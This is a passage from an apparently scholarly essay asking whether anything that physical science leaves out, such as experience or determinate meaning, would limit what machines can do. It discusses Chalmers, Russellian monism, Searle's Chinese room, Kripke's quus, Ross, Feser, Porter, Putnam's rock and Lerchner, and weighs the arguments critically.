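It follows that nobody could deduce the truths about experience from a physical account, even a complete one.

In support of the first premise, Chalmers points out that relativity and quantum mechanics introduced new structures and new dynamics but nothing of a different kind. Physicists posit a new property to explain how things behave, and they describe it by what it contributes to that behaviour. Better physics would therefore not supply the missing ontology or narrow the gap, because a newly discovered particle or force would also be defined by what it does.

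The second premise allows for surprising deductions. Someone with unlimited powers of calculation could deduce from the positions and motions of enough water molecules that a pan of water will boil, and from those of a larger collection of molecules that a cell will divide. But boiling and dividing are themselves patterns of arrangement and change.

Someone might try to derive experience from structure by way of representation. A physical account might imply that a brain represents a ripe tomato, and representing a tomato in the right way might be all there is to seeing red. Chalmers replies that this argument uses "represent" in two senses. In one sense, a brain represents a tomato if it responds to tomatoes and produces suitable behaviour. A physical account can imply this, but such representation does not obviously involve experience. In the other sense, representing a tomato means having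 an experience as of a tomato, which the physical account does not obviously imply. He thinks that "information" and "perception" raise the same problem.

The best-known support for the third premise is Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. She could have learned every fact about structure and dynamics from black-and-white books, so if she learns a new fact when she leaves, it is not about structure or dynamics.

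Experience has some structure. For example, orange looks more like red than like blue, and a diagram can show this. Chalmers answers that these are similarities between particular feelings, and that someone could know the abstract pattern without knowing any of the feelings. His answer is plausible for a simple pattern, but less obviously right for the full set of relations among the colours people can see, which is so asymmetrical that one colour might not be able to take another's place in it.

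Roelofs, in *The Compatibility of the Structure-and-Dynamics Argument and Phenomenal Functionalism about Space*, responds to a more technical objection by Daniel Stoljar and Melissa Ebbers. Chalmers counts facts about space as structural, but elsewhere he defines spatial terms by their role in causing spatial experiences. Truths about space would then imply truths about experience by definition, and the claim that no truth about experience follows from structural truths would be false for a trivial reason. Roelofs argues that a small and well-motivated change to the premise avoids this. The objection shows how hard it is to define "structure" precisely, even though the problem seems to lie in the wording.

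Daniel Dennett raises a deeper objection by comparing people who think experience poses a special problem with the vitalists, who thought that life needed some extra ingredient. Chalmers replies that vitalists doubted whether physical processes could explain what organisms do, such as grow and reproduce. Once biologists had explained these functions, nothing about life was left to explain, but he says that something about experience does seem to be left over. This is a good answer to the comparison, but the vitalists' mistake is still a reason to be cautious about our sense of what physics could never explain.

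The argument needs a further step to reach a conclusion about what exists. Nobody could deduce experience from physics, and Chalmers infers from this that experience is something beyond the physical as we now describe it. His thought experiment about zombies relies on the same inference. Most replies accept some kind of gap in our understanding but reject the inference.

### Russellian monism

One response, Russellian monism, builds on Russell's view that physics describes only structure. It holds that further properties underlie that structure, and that experience consists at least partly of those properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares these properties to the shape of a ball. A ball rolls when someone pushes it because it is round. In the same way, an electron repels other electrons because of some underlying property, which physicists know only by its effects.

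In one version, Goff's panpsychism, the underlying properties are themselves simple forms of experience. In another, called panprotopsychism, an electron feels nothing, but its underlying properties can make up an experience when enough of them combine in the right arrangement. On this view, conscious beings could be as rare as most people think they are.

Russellian monism is appealing because it lets experience help cause behaviour without changing any law of physics. If pain is separate from the physical world, it is hard to see how it could make a hand pull away from a stove, since the nerves and muscles already seem sufficient. For the Russellian monist, pain is what some of the physical processes in the brain are like in themselves, so the two are not rival causes. On this view, Mary's black-and-white lessons would have covered only the structural facts, so what she learns on leaving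 the room might be a non-structural physical fact.

The hardest problem for the view is explaining how small experiences, or ingredients of experience, could combine into one person's experience. Goff concedes this problem. William James objected in 1890 that a collection of subjects could apparently exist without adding up to any further subject. Some defenders reply that we may overlook the ingredients. A taste can seem simple even if it is a blend of sweet, sour, salty, bitter and umami. This may explain why nobody notices the ingredients, but not how they combine.

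Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Robert Howell, is that the underlying properties seem to have no effects. Suppose one property underlies negative charge in our world, but a different one could have. Electrons would have behaved the same way with either, so the particular property seems to make no difference. Defenders answer that something can be a cause even if another thing could have had the same effect, just as a brick can break a window that a stone would also have broken. That seems right about causation, but it gives physicists no reason to believe in the property.

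The physicist Sean Carroll makes the complaint more general in *Consciousness and the Laws of Physics*. He argues that what we know of physics should make us sceptical of changing its laws to account for the mind, and that without such a change it is hard to see what mental aspects of matter would explain. Chalmers finds Russellian monism attractive but admits that nobody has worked out a detailed theory of this kind. No experiment so far counts against it, but this lends it little support, because it was designed to leave every prediction of physics unchanged.

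### Replies to the argument

Ontic structural realism, whose best-known defenders include James Ladyman and Don Ross, is the view that structure is all there is. Epistemic structural realism is the weaker view that structure is all that science lets us know. Both views draw support from the history of physics. In the 1820s Augustin Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects by assuming that light is a vibration in an ether that fills space. Physicists later gave up the ether, but his equations, and the structure they describe, survived in the theory of electromagnetism.

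If structure is all there is, physicists leave out nothing when they describe only structure, and there is nothing missing for Russellian monists to supply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Chalmers's worry that such a world would seem to have no substance or qualities. Many people share the feeling that relations need things to relate, but that feeling is weak evidence about electrons. Newman's objection is harder to answer. A purely mathematical pattern also has structure, so defenders of the view must explain what makes the world's structure physical. If they answer that it is causal, they must say what causation adds. They must also show that experience is structure, which the history of optics does not establish.

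Many physicalists accept that Mary learns something but attribute this to a difference between concepts. The concept of water differs from the concept of H₂O, and chemists had to discover that both refer to the same substance. They argue that "what red looks like" and some description of brain activity might likewise refer to the same process. On this view, Mary already knew about the process and gains a new concept of it when she sees red.

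Chalmers replies that someone who knew every physical truth could deduce that water is H₂O, because they could work out which stuff flows, freezes and fills the rivers, but they could not deduce that a particular pattern of brain activity is the experience of red. The physicalist has to accept this second identity as basic, and Chalmers argues that elsewhere only fundamental laws of nature are basic in this way.

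Physicalists respond by trying to explain why concepts of experience are special. People acquire them by having the experiences, and may simply recognise red when they see it, without describing it. If so, no description would lead to such a concept, and we should expect a gap even if the world contained nothing extra. Similarly, a traveller with a perfect map can still fail to know where she is, and when she finds out, she has not discovered another place. Chalmers points out that telling Mary her location would not teach her about red, so the comparison is not exact. Still, it shows that a person can lack knowledge without the world containing an extra ingredient, which seriously weakens the inference from what we can deduce to what exists.

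Illusionists reject the third premise more drastically. They believe that people see, feel pain and talk about both, but that experience, conceived as something beyond these functions, only seems to exist. Science would then have to explain why people are so convinced that they have it, and a full account of the brain's mechanisms could in principle do that.

Chalmers thinks that illusionism denies the obvious. He argues that explaining why other people talk about experience might remove one reason to believe they have it, but each of us also has direct evidence of our own. Illusionists deny that this evidence is as direct as it appears. Chalmers concedes that the dispute usually ends in a clash of intuitions, and adds that the large majority of people share his. Illusionism is hard to believe, but the popularity of Chalmers's intuition doesn't refute it, because most people would also share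 that intuition if evolution had built the illusion into human brains.

### A universe without left and right

Jessica Taylor, a former research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests these positions on a simpler quality than colour. In *Does it feel any different to be reverse chiral life*, an essay on her blog Unstable Ontology, she imagines a universe whose physics does not distinguish left from right. Physicists discovered in 1957 that the physics of our own universe does. In Taylor's universe, no measurement could detect the change if everything were replaced by its mirror image.

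Physics could leave out handedness. Changing the coordinates of every point from (x, y, z) to (−x, −y, −z) would reverse the whole universe but leave every distance the same. The distance between two points depends on the squares of the differences between their coordinates, and changing a number's sign doesn't change its square. A complete table of the distances between the numerals on a clock would therefore fit an ordinary clock and a backwards one equally well.

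Yet an ordinary clock looks different from a backwards one. Some philosophers in Taylor's universe therefore conclude that physicists have missed something. The dualists say absolute handedness belongs to the soul, and the Russellian monists say it belongs to the intrinsic nature of matter, where no instrument can detect it. Both think that people on a mirror-image Earth would have mirror-image experiences.

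Other philosophers in that universe deny this. They admit that nobody can define "left" using only words that apply equally to a thing and its mirror image. But they point out that a person's brain activity differs between looking at an ordinary clock and looking at a backwards one, and that the two patterns are not mirror images of each other. A scientist could therefore tell which clock the person was seeing from facts that don't involve absolute handedness. These philosophers identify the experience with the pattern of brain activity, and conclude that life on the mirror-image Earth would feel exactly the same.

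Taylor agrees with them and thinks colour is a reasonably close parallel. Even if matter has hidden qualities, she finds it more plausible to identify the experience of red with something neuroscientists can detect. She is less sure about consciousness itself.

She is right to be less sure. Physics in her universe can still describe how a left hand differs from a right one, since no rotation will make them match, and it can describe a backwards clock on the wall of an otherwise normal room. It leaves out only which of two mirror-image universes is the real one, and it is easy to believe that there is no such fact. Mary's ignorance of red seems to involve more than that. The parallel also assumes that people have experiences and concerns only whether those experiences would be different, so it can't explain why there is any experience at all. And a dualist about handedness would insist that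 the mirror-image people do feel different.

The parallel does undermine the inference that a universe must contain an extra ingredient if its physics can't define a difference that seems plain to see. The difference between left and right seems plain from the look of a hand, yet no one can define it in the language of that universe's physics.

### What follows if the argument is sound

If all these replies fail, a complete physical account of the world does not imply the truths about experience, and we would have to recognise experience, or something that gives rise to it, as a basic part of nature. That would be a new ontology in the philosopher's sense and a major discovery about experience or matter, but engineers could do little with it.

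Michael Faraday used electricity to make a wire turn around a magnet in 1821, more than seventy years before anyone identified the electron. Engineers have since designed motors by knowing how charges behave, without knowing what charge is in itself. If charge has an intrinsic nature, the copper in those motors already had it, as the silicon in a computer chip would. Chalmers, who gives the most careful version of the structure argument, sees good reason to think that neural or computational mechanisms can do everything that cognition does.

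He does take seriously the view that the laws of physics leave gaps and experience fills them. If so, experience changes what brains do, and a machine without it might behave differently. He suggests that quantum mechanics leaves room for this, because on one disputed interpretation a conscious observation changes the state of a physical system. But the structure argument is no evidence for such gaps, since it is equally compatible with views on which there are none. Only physics or neuroscience could show that they exist.

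The argument also covers less of the mind than the structure claim does. Chalmers allows that a physical account can imply that a system represents things, if representing them means responding to them and acting suitably. Critics of AI often think that this is too little, and that a thought is *about* its object in a way that no pattern of responses could capture, but they need a separate argument for that.

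## Whether thought has content that structure cannot fix

A pocket calculator would keep working if everyone forgot what numbers were. Its circuits respond to voltages, and people supply the meaning of the digits on its display. Many critics of AI think the same is true of every computer, but not of human thought.

### The man with the rulebook

Searle imagines a man who answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook, without understanding them. *The problems with the Chinese room argument* (SelfAwarePatterns, 2019) explains that the man is meant to be doing what a computer's processor does. His rules identify symbols by their shape (syntax), but understanding requires a grasp of their meaning (semantics). Because the man has all the syntax without any semantics, Searle concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding.

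According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that includes the rulebook and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese, just as a person understands English although no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and work entirely in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not know which symbol means "hamburger". But if someone asked him in Chinese whether he understood the story, he would say yes and discuss the hamburger. Defenders of the systems reply conclude that his head now contains two minds, and that only one of them is denying in English that it understands. Searle finds this absurd, but his opponents would predict the English denial.

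We also have reason to distrust our first impression of the room. If the rulebook were a language model that needed a trillion steps of arithmetic for each word, and the man did one step a second, he would take more than 30,000 years to produce his first word. Nobody has reliable intuitions about a process that slow, though its slowness doesn't prove that the system understands.

*Searle's Chinese Box* (Hauser, 1997) separates the claim that computers can think from the claim that programs are minds. Searle uses the Chinese room argument to attack only the second claim. He believes that brains understand because of their biological powers, and that a machine with equivalent powers could understand too.

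### Addition and its rival

Saul Kripke, in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, found a problem that affects people as well as computers. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic says that, given what she has always meant by "plus", she should have answered 5. On the sceptic's hypothesis she meant a different function, "quus":

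x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Every sum she has ever done fits both functions. Remembering that she said "plus" doesn't help, because the sceptic is asking what she meant by it. Even if she had once told herself "I mean plus, not quus", the sceptic could ask what she meant by those words too. The same problem arises for people who have added larger numbers, because the sceptic can move the dividing line above their largest sum. As with Newman's objection, too many rival descriptions fit the same facts. The sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function she meant, and Kripke adds that not even an omniscient God could find one in her past.

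The same doubt arises about machines. A calculator that displayed 5 for 68 + 57 would be broken only if it was supposed to add, and Kripke argues that nothing in its circuits settles what it was supposed to do. Its owner could ask the designer, but the sceptic would then ask what the designer meant. Kripke turned this into a general argument against the computer model of the mind. He hinted at the argument in a footnote and developed it in unpublished lectures (Feser, 2012, *Kripke contra computationalism*).

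### From indeterminacy to an immaterial mind

Kripke's sceptic denies that anyone determinately means addition. In *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, Ross (1992) took it as obvious that people do, and drew a different conclusion.

1. Some thinking is determinate, meaning that it has one definite form and excludes incompatible ones.
2. No physical process is determinate in this way.
3. So some thinking is not wholly a physical process.

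His first premise is about formal thinking, such as arithmetic and logic. Someone might reason that if it is raining, the streets are wet, and that since it is raining, the streets are wet. Her inference is valid because no inference of that form can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Her single inference has this guarantee, even though the guarantee covers countless cases she will never consider. If her thinking were equally an instance of a rival form that failed for very long sentences, she would not be reasoning validly. Similarly, someone who really squares 4 is doing something that would also give the right answer for any other number.

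For the second premise, Ross adapts Kripke's case. We can always invent a rival function that differs from addition only in cases the machine will never reach. One of his examples gives ordinary sums for 10⁴⁰ years and adds an extra 1 after that. No machine will last long enough for its outputs to distinguish this function from addition, and Ross insists that a finer description of its mechanism would not help. Since the machine fits incompatible functions equally well, he concludes that it realises none of them and adds only "the way puppets walk".

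He applies the argument to the brain too. If a human being were only a physical object, nothing would determine which program that object was running. The same would be true of any causal role that physical states could play, so functionalism also fails. But people do add, so he infers that they are not only physical objects.

Someone might resist the argument by saying that people never really add, but only come close. Ross replies that denying that people add requires a definite idea of addition, and that having such an idea is already determinate thinking. Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, adds that if nobody ever reasons validly, then neither do the philosophers who argue for this conclusion. This is a serious objection to the claim that nobody adds. It has less force against the view that people's thoughts are definite enough to distinguish addition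 from quaddition and any other rival they consider, but don't exclude in advance every rival that anyone could define.

Feser discusses an objection that Robert Pasnau raised against a similar argument in Aquinas. Someone can think about a red sports car without having a red thought, so a thought about a determinate function might not itself be determinate. Feser answers that the thinking is determinate too, because when someone reasons validly, the reasoning itself has the valid form. This avoids inferring a property of the thought from a property of its object, but it means that the precision of mathematics can't support the first premise on its own. The argument also needs an equally precise fact about the person doing the mathematics.

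It is also unclear what would make an immaterial thought about plus and not quus. Feser answers with a borrowed distinction between signs that have a nature apart from their meaning and signs that don't. Smoke is a sign of fire but is also a cloud of particles, and a written word is also ink. A concept, in his view, has no nature apart from its meaning, so the sceptic can't ask what else it might have meant. Kripke thought a basic state of this kind was mysterious, and Feser replies that mystery is better than incoherence. That may be true, but if we can accept as a basic fact that a state means plus, we need a separate reason to deny that a brain state could mean plus in the same way.

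### What could make a thought about addition

Some philosophers who think people are wholly physical, including W. V. Quine and Daniel Dennett, accept that meaning is to some degree indeterminate. Others look for physical facts that would fix meaning.

On causal theories, roughly, a brain state means "cow" if cows reliably cause it. Mistakes are an obvious difficulty, because a horse on a dark night can also cause the state, and the theory has to explain why the state doesn't mean "cow or badly lit horse". Thoughts about numbers are harder still to explain, since numbers don't cause anything. Feser adds an example from John Haldane. Every triangle is trilateral, so the same figures cause thoughts of both, yet having three angles is a different property from having three sides. A defender can reasonably answer that the two thoughts play different roles inside the thinker, since one person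 may count corners while another counts edges. But that answer relies on more than causes in the outside world.

On a dispositional theory, the woman meant addition because she would have answered 125 if someone had asked. Kripke objected that everyone's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. People are also disposed to make mistakes. If she often forgets to carry, the theory seems to imply that her wrong answers are correct answers for some other function.

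The theory does better if we look at how she gets her answers. She adds 8 and 7 to make 15, writes down 5 and carries 1, then adds 6, 5 and 1 to make 12. Nothing in this procedure checks whether either number has reached 57. Someone who was quadding would need an extra step, so she would differ physically from someone adding even before her first large sum. Kripke's original example is therefore less troubling than it looks. Rival functions that differ from addition only for sums too long for any brain are harder to exclude, because the mechanism fails on those sums and we must explain why this counts as a failure to add. Stabler argues in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* that the standard account of computing a function can avoid Kripke's criticism without circularity.

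Theories of biological function try to explain what counts as a malfunction. A heart that stops pumping has malfunctioned, although nobody designed it, because hearts exist today as a result of pumping blood in the past. Similarly, if a brain mechanism became established because it tracked quantities correctly, losing track of a quantity would be a malfunction. Feser objects with a case from Hilary Putnam. Suppose some structure in a dog's brain evolved because it helped dogs to get meat. A vegetable substitute that looked, smelled and tasted the same would satisfy and nourish the dog just as well, so evolution alone doesn't seem to settle whether the structure means "meat" or "edible thing that tastes like this". The case is awkward for the theory, though perhaps a dog's thoughts really are that vague, and people can make theirs more precise by learning chemistry and reading labels.

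None of these theories has won general agreement, but any that worked for brains could also apply to machines. A robot's camera can connect its internal states to cows, and a program has dispositions and a procedure for carrying digits. When engineers train a network to add, they adjust it after it gives wrong sums, and this history provides a standard by which 5 is a mistake. A critic who says the standard comes from the engineers could say the same of children, who also learn addition from people who correct them.

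If all these theories fail, human brain states have no definite meaning either, and we must either add something non-physical to people or accept that human meaning is indeterminate. A calculator would give the same answers in both cases. If it takes numbers of up to eight digits, it can receive 10¹⁶ different pairs, and a machine that checked a billion sums a second could verify them all in about 116 days. Ross is right that this would not prove the calculator computes addition for infinitely many numbers. But he also grants that machines may get the results we do even more reliably than we do, so his argument does not support the capability premise.

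### The argument applied to today's AI

In his blog post *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) responds to the *Nature* commentary that credited current AI with general intelligence. He relies on Searle's distinction between syntax and semantics rather than the argument about indeterminacy, though he has defended that argument at length elsewhere and links to his older post on Kripke.

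The commentary adopts a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. Feser objects that a mere simulation of intelligence would also fit this definition. He compares the reasoning to that of a miner who defines gold as a yellow metal and concludes that his find is gold, when it could be pyrite. For Feser, intelligence is the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He sees skill at mathematics, language and science as a result of this capacity, not as intelligence itself.

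He then argues that we already know AI lacks it. The letters "love" usually go with the concept of love, so a program that tracks letters can produce suitable sentences without the concept. It sometimes makes mistakes when the two don't go together. More data or a better algorithm may prevent these mistakes, but he thinks this only makes the simulation more convincing, as when stage magicians improve a trick. We don't weigh evidence about whether Penn and Teller do real magic, because we know what kind of methods they use.

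Feser's complaint about the definition is fair if the question is whether a machine has a mind, which a test of performance can't settle. But he assumes too much in his comparison with magic. Neurons also respond to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings, so if physical methods like these rule out understanding, the brain doesn't understand anything either. Feser can accept this, since he thinks the intellect is partly immaterial. But his conclusion then depends on that doctrine, so it is not the "simple and straightforward conceptual point" about computers he takes it to be. Experiments are needed to find out how much a network learns about love from the words that surround "love" in text.

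In a comment on the post, a reader asked whether there was anything computers would never be able to do because they lack intelligence. Another replied that this missed the point, which was that no machine could understand what it was doing, however impressive the results. That seems a fair reading of the post, which allows that engineers may keep removing the slips.

### An AI that knows only state machines

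In *Friendly AI and the limits of computational epistemology*, Mitchell Porter (2012) worried about what such a machine could find out. He was addressing the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which hoped to design a "friendly" AI whose power would be good for people. He thought a friendly AI would need a true account of what exists, a true morality and enough intelligence to beat its rivals, and he expected the first to be hard to get.

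A state machine, such as a simple traffic light, is a set of states with rules for moving between them. A program given only a record of the light's changes could infer that it has three states that follow a fixed order, but not that one of them is red. Porter uses the term "computational epistemology" for reasoning that looks for the simplest state machine that could have produced the data. This method can establish that Z probably caused Y and Y probably caused X, but not what any of these states is like.

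An AI that reasoned only in this way might therefore build a model of human beings that got every causal connection right, yet not know that one of its symbols stood for pain unless its programmers told it. Porter thinks meaning poses the same problem, because people read meaning into a program's states, whereas a conscious mind's states are intrinsically about things. He concludes that no AI limited to this method could arrive at the true ontology. People can go deeper, he says, because they are conscious and know from experience that experience exists.

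Commenters on LessWrong disagreed with Porter. One thought he was making a category error, like someone who believes our knowledge of circuit design is incomplete because it doesn't mention the classes programmers define in Java. Another suggested that an AI could search through possible ontologies until it found the right one. Porter conceded that an AI could start with an assumption about which physical states are which feelings, and might then work out what it would take to have a feeling no human has had. But he held that it couldn't infer pain from facts about causes without that assumption.

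The most pointed reply was that a list of the thousand brightest objects in the night sky could be complete without mentioning the Evening Star, since it would include Venus, which is the same object. Physicalists answer the story of Mary in the same way, but Porter would deny that pain could be identical to anything in current physics.

Another commenter asked what practical difference this made to someone who wanted a device that worked and didn't turn the world into paperclips. The answer in the thread was that an AGI could hardly act ethically if it didn't know who was conscious. An AI with a false theory of consciousness might protect things that feel nothing and neglect those that suffer. This answer concerns safe design, which Porter treats as a separate task from winning the race to build a powerful AI. He fears that designers will win that race after building their own mistakes about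 the mind into the machine.

Porter does claim a limit on what the machine could know, but this need not limit what it could do. He says that the causal process involving conscious qualities should be computable, in the sense that a computer could simulate it. If so, a good enough simulation of Porter would write the same post, including the passage on why computers cannot grasp the post's meaning. He could still insist that the simulation knew nothing about pain, but its philosophical essays would be as good as his.

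### Whether a rock can compute

So far we have assumed that there is a fact about which state machine a computer is. In 1988 Hilary Putnam challenged this assumption by arguing that every ordinary object implements every finite automaton that receives no input. A finite automaton is a state machine with a limited number of states.

A light that blinks once a minute has two states, ON and OFF, and each leads to the other. The exact physical state of a rock warming in the sun never repeats, so we can name its states at four successive moments r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, and label them as follows.

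| Time | State of the rock | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | r₁ | ON |
| 12:01 | r₂ | OFF |
| 12:02 | r₃ | ON |
| 12:03 | r₄ | OFF |

If ON means "r₁ or r₃" and OFF means "r₂ or r₄", the rock has gone through the sequence the automaton requires. With enough moments and labels, we could do this for any program, including one that a functionalist thinks would have a mind. Functionalism would then imply that every rock has every kind of mind.

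Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system implements a computation only if it would also have behaved correctly in circumstances that didn't arise. The table records only what the rock did. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:01, the rock would have entered some other state, and the table has no label for it. A real blinking light would still have gone off after being on. The requirement is stricter for devices with inputs. If pressing a switch is supposed to change ON to OFF, then pressing it would have to do so at every moment, including those when nobody presses it.

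He admitted that even the stricter condition is too weak for very simple automata. Any object that contains a reliable clock and a part that stays where it is set, like a dial, can satisfy it for an automaton without inputs. He therefore required the states of a complex computation to have parts. A memory of a hundred cells, each holding 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. Each cell must correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those parts must affect one another as the program specifies for every possible state. Engineers worked hard to make computer chips that can do this, and there is no reason to think that a rock can.

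This account also helps with Kripke's calculator. If the calculator would have displayed 125 for 68 + 57, it isn't computing quus, even if nobody ever presses those keys. But counterfactual behaviour still can't distinguish functions that differ only on sums beyond the machine's physical limits.

### The mapmaker

*The Abstraction Fallacy* (Lerchner, 2026) argues that computation is not an intrinsic physical process. The physics of a chip is continuous, so someone must divide its range of voltages into a finite set of meaningful states before anyone can describe it as a sequence of 0s and 1s. Lerchner compares this step to creating an alphabet. He calls whoever does it a mapmaker, and holds that the mapmaker must already have experiences. He concludes that computation depends on experience, and that explaining experience by computation reverses the order of dependence.

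This is partly right. Suppose a circuit gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If "high" means 1, the circuit computes AND, because its output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If "high" means 0 and "low" means 1, the same circuit computes OR, because its output is 1 when at least one input is 1. The circuit meets Chalmers's conditions under both readings, so the conditions don't settle which function it computes, and the choice is up to us.

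But we don't impose the division into two states in the same way. Engineers build digital circuits that push a drifting voltage back towards one of two levels, and the circuits would do this even if nobody were watching. A neuron likewise fires or doesn't fire. We choose which level to call 1, but there are two levels whatever we call them. A functionalist can say that experience depends on this causal organisation, which stays the same whichever names we choose. To rule that out, Lerchner needs to show that causal organisation is not enough for experience. The dependence of labels on a mapmaker doesn't show this.

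He distinguishes simulating a mind from instantiating one. In a simulation, physical vehicles such as voltages cause everything that happens, and what they represent has no effect. In an instantiation, the system's physical make-up constitutes the experience. He compares simulating a mind to simulating photosynthesis on a computer, which makes no glucose. Critics answer that this depends on what is being modelled, since a simulated pocket calculator gives real answers. If thinking is more like calculation than like photosynthesis, which the comparison doesn't settle, a good enough simulation of thinking would be thinking.

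Critics also ask what the mapmaker is. Lerchner treats its work as a physical process that uses energy. If brains carry out this process, he needs to explain why an artificial system couldn't do so by computing. He could say that only a being with experience can have real concepts. That would answer the critics, but it comes close to assuming what he set out to prove, because a functionalist thinks that having concepts consists of the right kind of processing.

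Lerchner answers the charge that he unfairly favours living things by saying that his argument doesn't require biology. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious, but only because of what it is physically made of, never because of its program. Others would object that nobody can rule out conscious software without a finished theory of consciousness. He replies that we need only a rigorous account of what computation is, and that waiting for a complete theory would put off the question of AI sentience indefinitely. The first answer clears up a misunderstanding, but the second is weaker, because we can't use an account of computation to show that a program doesn't amount to experience unless we already know something about what experience requires.

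He holds that none of this prevents a machine from behaving like a person, and that an AGI need not be conscious.

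## Whether anything science leaves out would limit a machine

A machine that translates a letter is judged by the words it produces. If people have something that science cannot describe and the machine lacks it, the translation will be worse only if the missing thing would have changed those words. The capability premise therefore depends on what causes human behaviour, and on whether a machine can reproduce those causes or get the same results in another way.

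### Causal closure and zombies

Physics is causally closed if every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. When a patient says "ouch", muscles move his lips, nerve signals move the muscles, and earlier electrical and chemical events in his brain produce the signals. If physics is closed, someone who traced this chain backwards would never find a gap that only something non-physical could fill.

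Closure is the starting point of a simple argument against the capability premise.

1. Everything people do when they perform an intellectual task, such as speaking or typing, has a sufficient physical cause.
2. A machine could reproduce the organisation of those causes, or as much of it as affects the results.
3. So a machine could match the results, whether or not it had anything beyond that organisation.

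The evidence for closure is good but indirect. Physiologists have studied nerves since the nineteenth century and have never found an impulse that lacked electrical and chemical causes, though nobody has traced every impulse in a living brain. Step 2 needs separate support, because physics could be closed and still include processes that no computer can reproduce, or a suitable program could exist that nobody could ever find. The mathematical arguments for the capability premise are meant to establish one of these possibilities.

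If the physical world is causally closed, a physicist's zombie twin, in Chalmers's sense of a physical duplicate without experience, would write the same papers as the original and argue at conferences that no physical theory explains her experiences. If zombies are possible, none of this work requires experience. If they are impossible because the right physical organisation always brings experience with it, engineers who reproduced that organisation would produce experience too, so the machine would perform equally well either way.

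However, a zombie is a physical duplicate of a person, including every neuron. An engineer has to work with other materials, and needs some reason to think that they can support the same organisation.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), Chalmers considers a change of materials from neurons to silicon. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. He imagines surgeons replacing someone's neurons one at a time with silicon chips. Each chip receives the same signals as the neuron it replaces and sends the same signals at the same moments, so the rest of the brain carries on as before. A patient looking at a bright red shirt therefore says the same things about it after every operation.

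Suppose the finished silicon brain has no experience. If experience vanished all at once, replacing just one of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons would have turned vivid red into nothing. If it faded gradually, at some stage the patient would have seen a faint pink while sincerely insisting that the shirt was bright red. He would have been badly wrong about his own experience, even though his reasoning and attention were normal. Chalmers finds both outcomes so implausible that he concludes the silicon brain would have the same experiences as the original.

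Some people are this wrong about what they see. Patients with Anton syndrome have gone blind through brain damage but insist that they can see. The syndrome weakens Chalmers's argument but doesn't refute it, because these patients also bump into furniture and invent explanations for doing so, whereas the man with the chips would walk around the furniture.

Searle imagined a worse outcome, in which the patient feels himself going blind but hears his own voice saying that he can see perfectly well. Searle and Chalmers disagree about what the patient would feel, but in this version they agree about what he would say. Lerchner in effect agrees with them, since he accepts that AGI is possible without experience. One can therefore be as sceptical as Lerchner about machine consciousness and still reject the capability premise.

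The thought experiment assumes that chips can do what neurons do. Real neurons respond to hormones, temperature and chemicals that drift over from their neighbours, and a chip that ignored these would alter the patient's behaviour. Neuroscientists might find that some of this is too hard to copy. The patient's behaviour would then change because the chips lacked some of the neurons' structure, not because they lacked something that structure can't capture.

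Some evidence suggests that experience helps people perform tasks. Patients with blindsight have damage to the part of the brain that first processes signals from the eyes, and they report seeing nothing in part of their field of view. When experimenters make them guess, they can often tell where a light flashed there or which way a line slopes. But they rarely use this information without prompting, so a thirsty patient may not reach for a glass of water on the blind side. Experience may make information available for planning, but the injury also destroyed much ordinary processing, which could explain the loss just as well. An engineer can also connect a robot's camera directly to its planning software.

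### Experience as a cause

Interactionists reject closure and hold that experience, or a soul, changes what the body does. Karl Popper, whose theory of knowledge Deutsch wants programmers to learn from, defended this view with the neurophysiologist John Eccles in *The Self and Its Brain* (1977). In 1992 Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck proposed a mechanism. An impulse that reaches the junction between two neurons releases a chemical messenger only some of the time. Beck and Eccles suggested that the release depends on a quantum event, and that the mind can change the probability of that event without adding energy.

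Suppose that physics alone gives each nerve impulse a 30% chance of releasing neurotransmitter, and that an effort to concentrate raises it to 40%. Over a thousand impulses there would be about 400 releases instead of 300, a difference that chance would almost never produce. Nobody has found such an effect. If neuroscientists did, it would be a regular connection between effort and release, and a programmer could simulate it by changing 30% to 40%. The effort itself might remain mysterious, but its influence on the neurons would be part of the structure that science can describe.

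Interactionism therefore predicts that a brain simulation based on present science would go wrong. It doesn't predict that machines must always fall short, because a computer could imitate any influence that followed a computable rule. If the influence were random, a random number generator would do just as well. Machines would always fall short only if the mind affected the brain in a way that was neither random nor computable and that reliably led to good answers.

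Russellian monists can say that experience causes behaviour without rejecting causal closure, because they take experience to be part of what physical processes are in themselves. But the matter in a computer chip follows the equations of physics exactly, whatever its intrinsic nature. Even if nothing in the chip combined into a mind, the chip would produce the same voltages and therefore the same answers, so the view gives no reason to expect a machine without a mind to be less capable.

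A panpsychist could add that when small experiences combine into a mind, the mind moves particles in ways that the equations for separate particles don't predict. Brains would then have an advantage over chips. But this addition would change the laws of physics, and Russellian monism was attractive chiefly because it didn't. Experimenters could look for this effect on particles, as they could for the one Beck and Eccles proposed.

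### Gödel's theorem and the mathematician

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that people can do something no computer can. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

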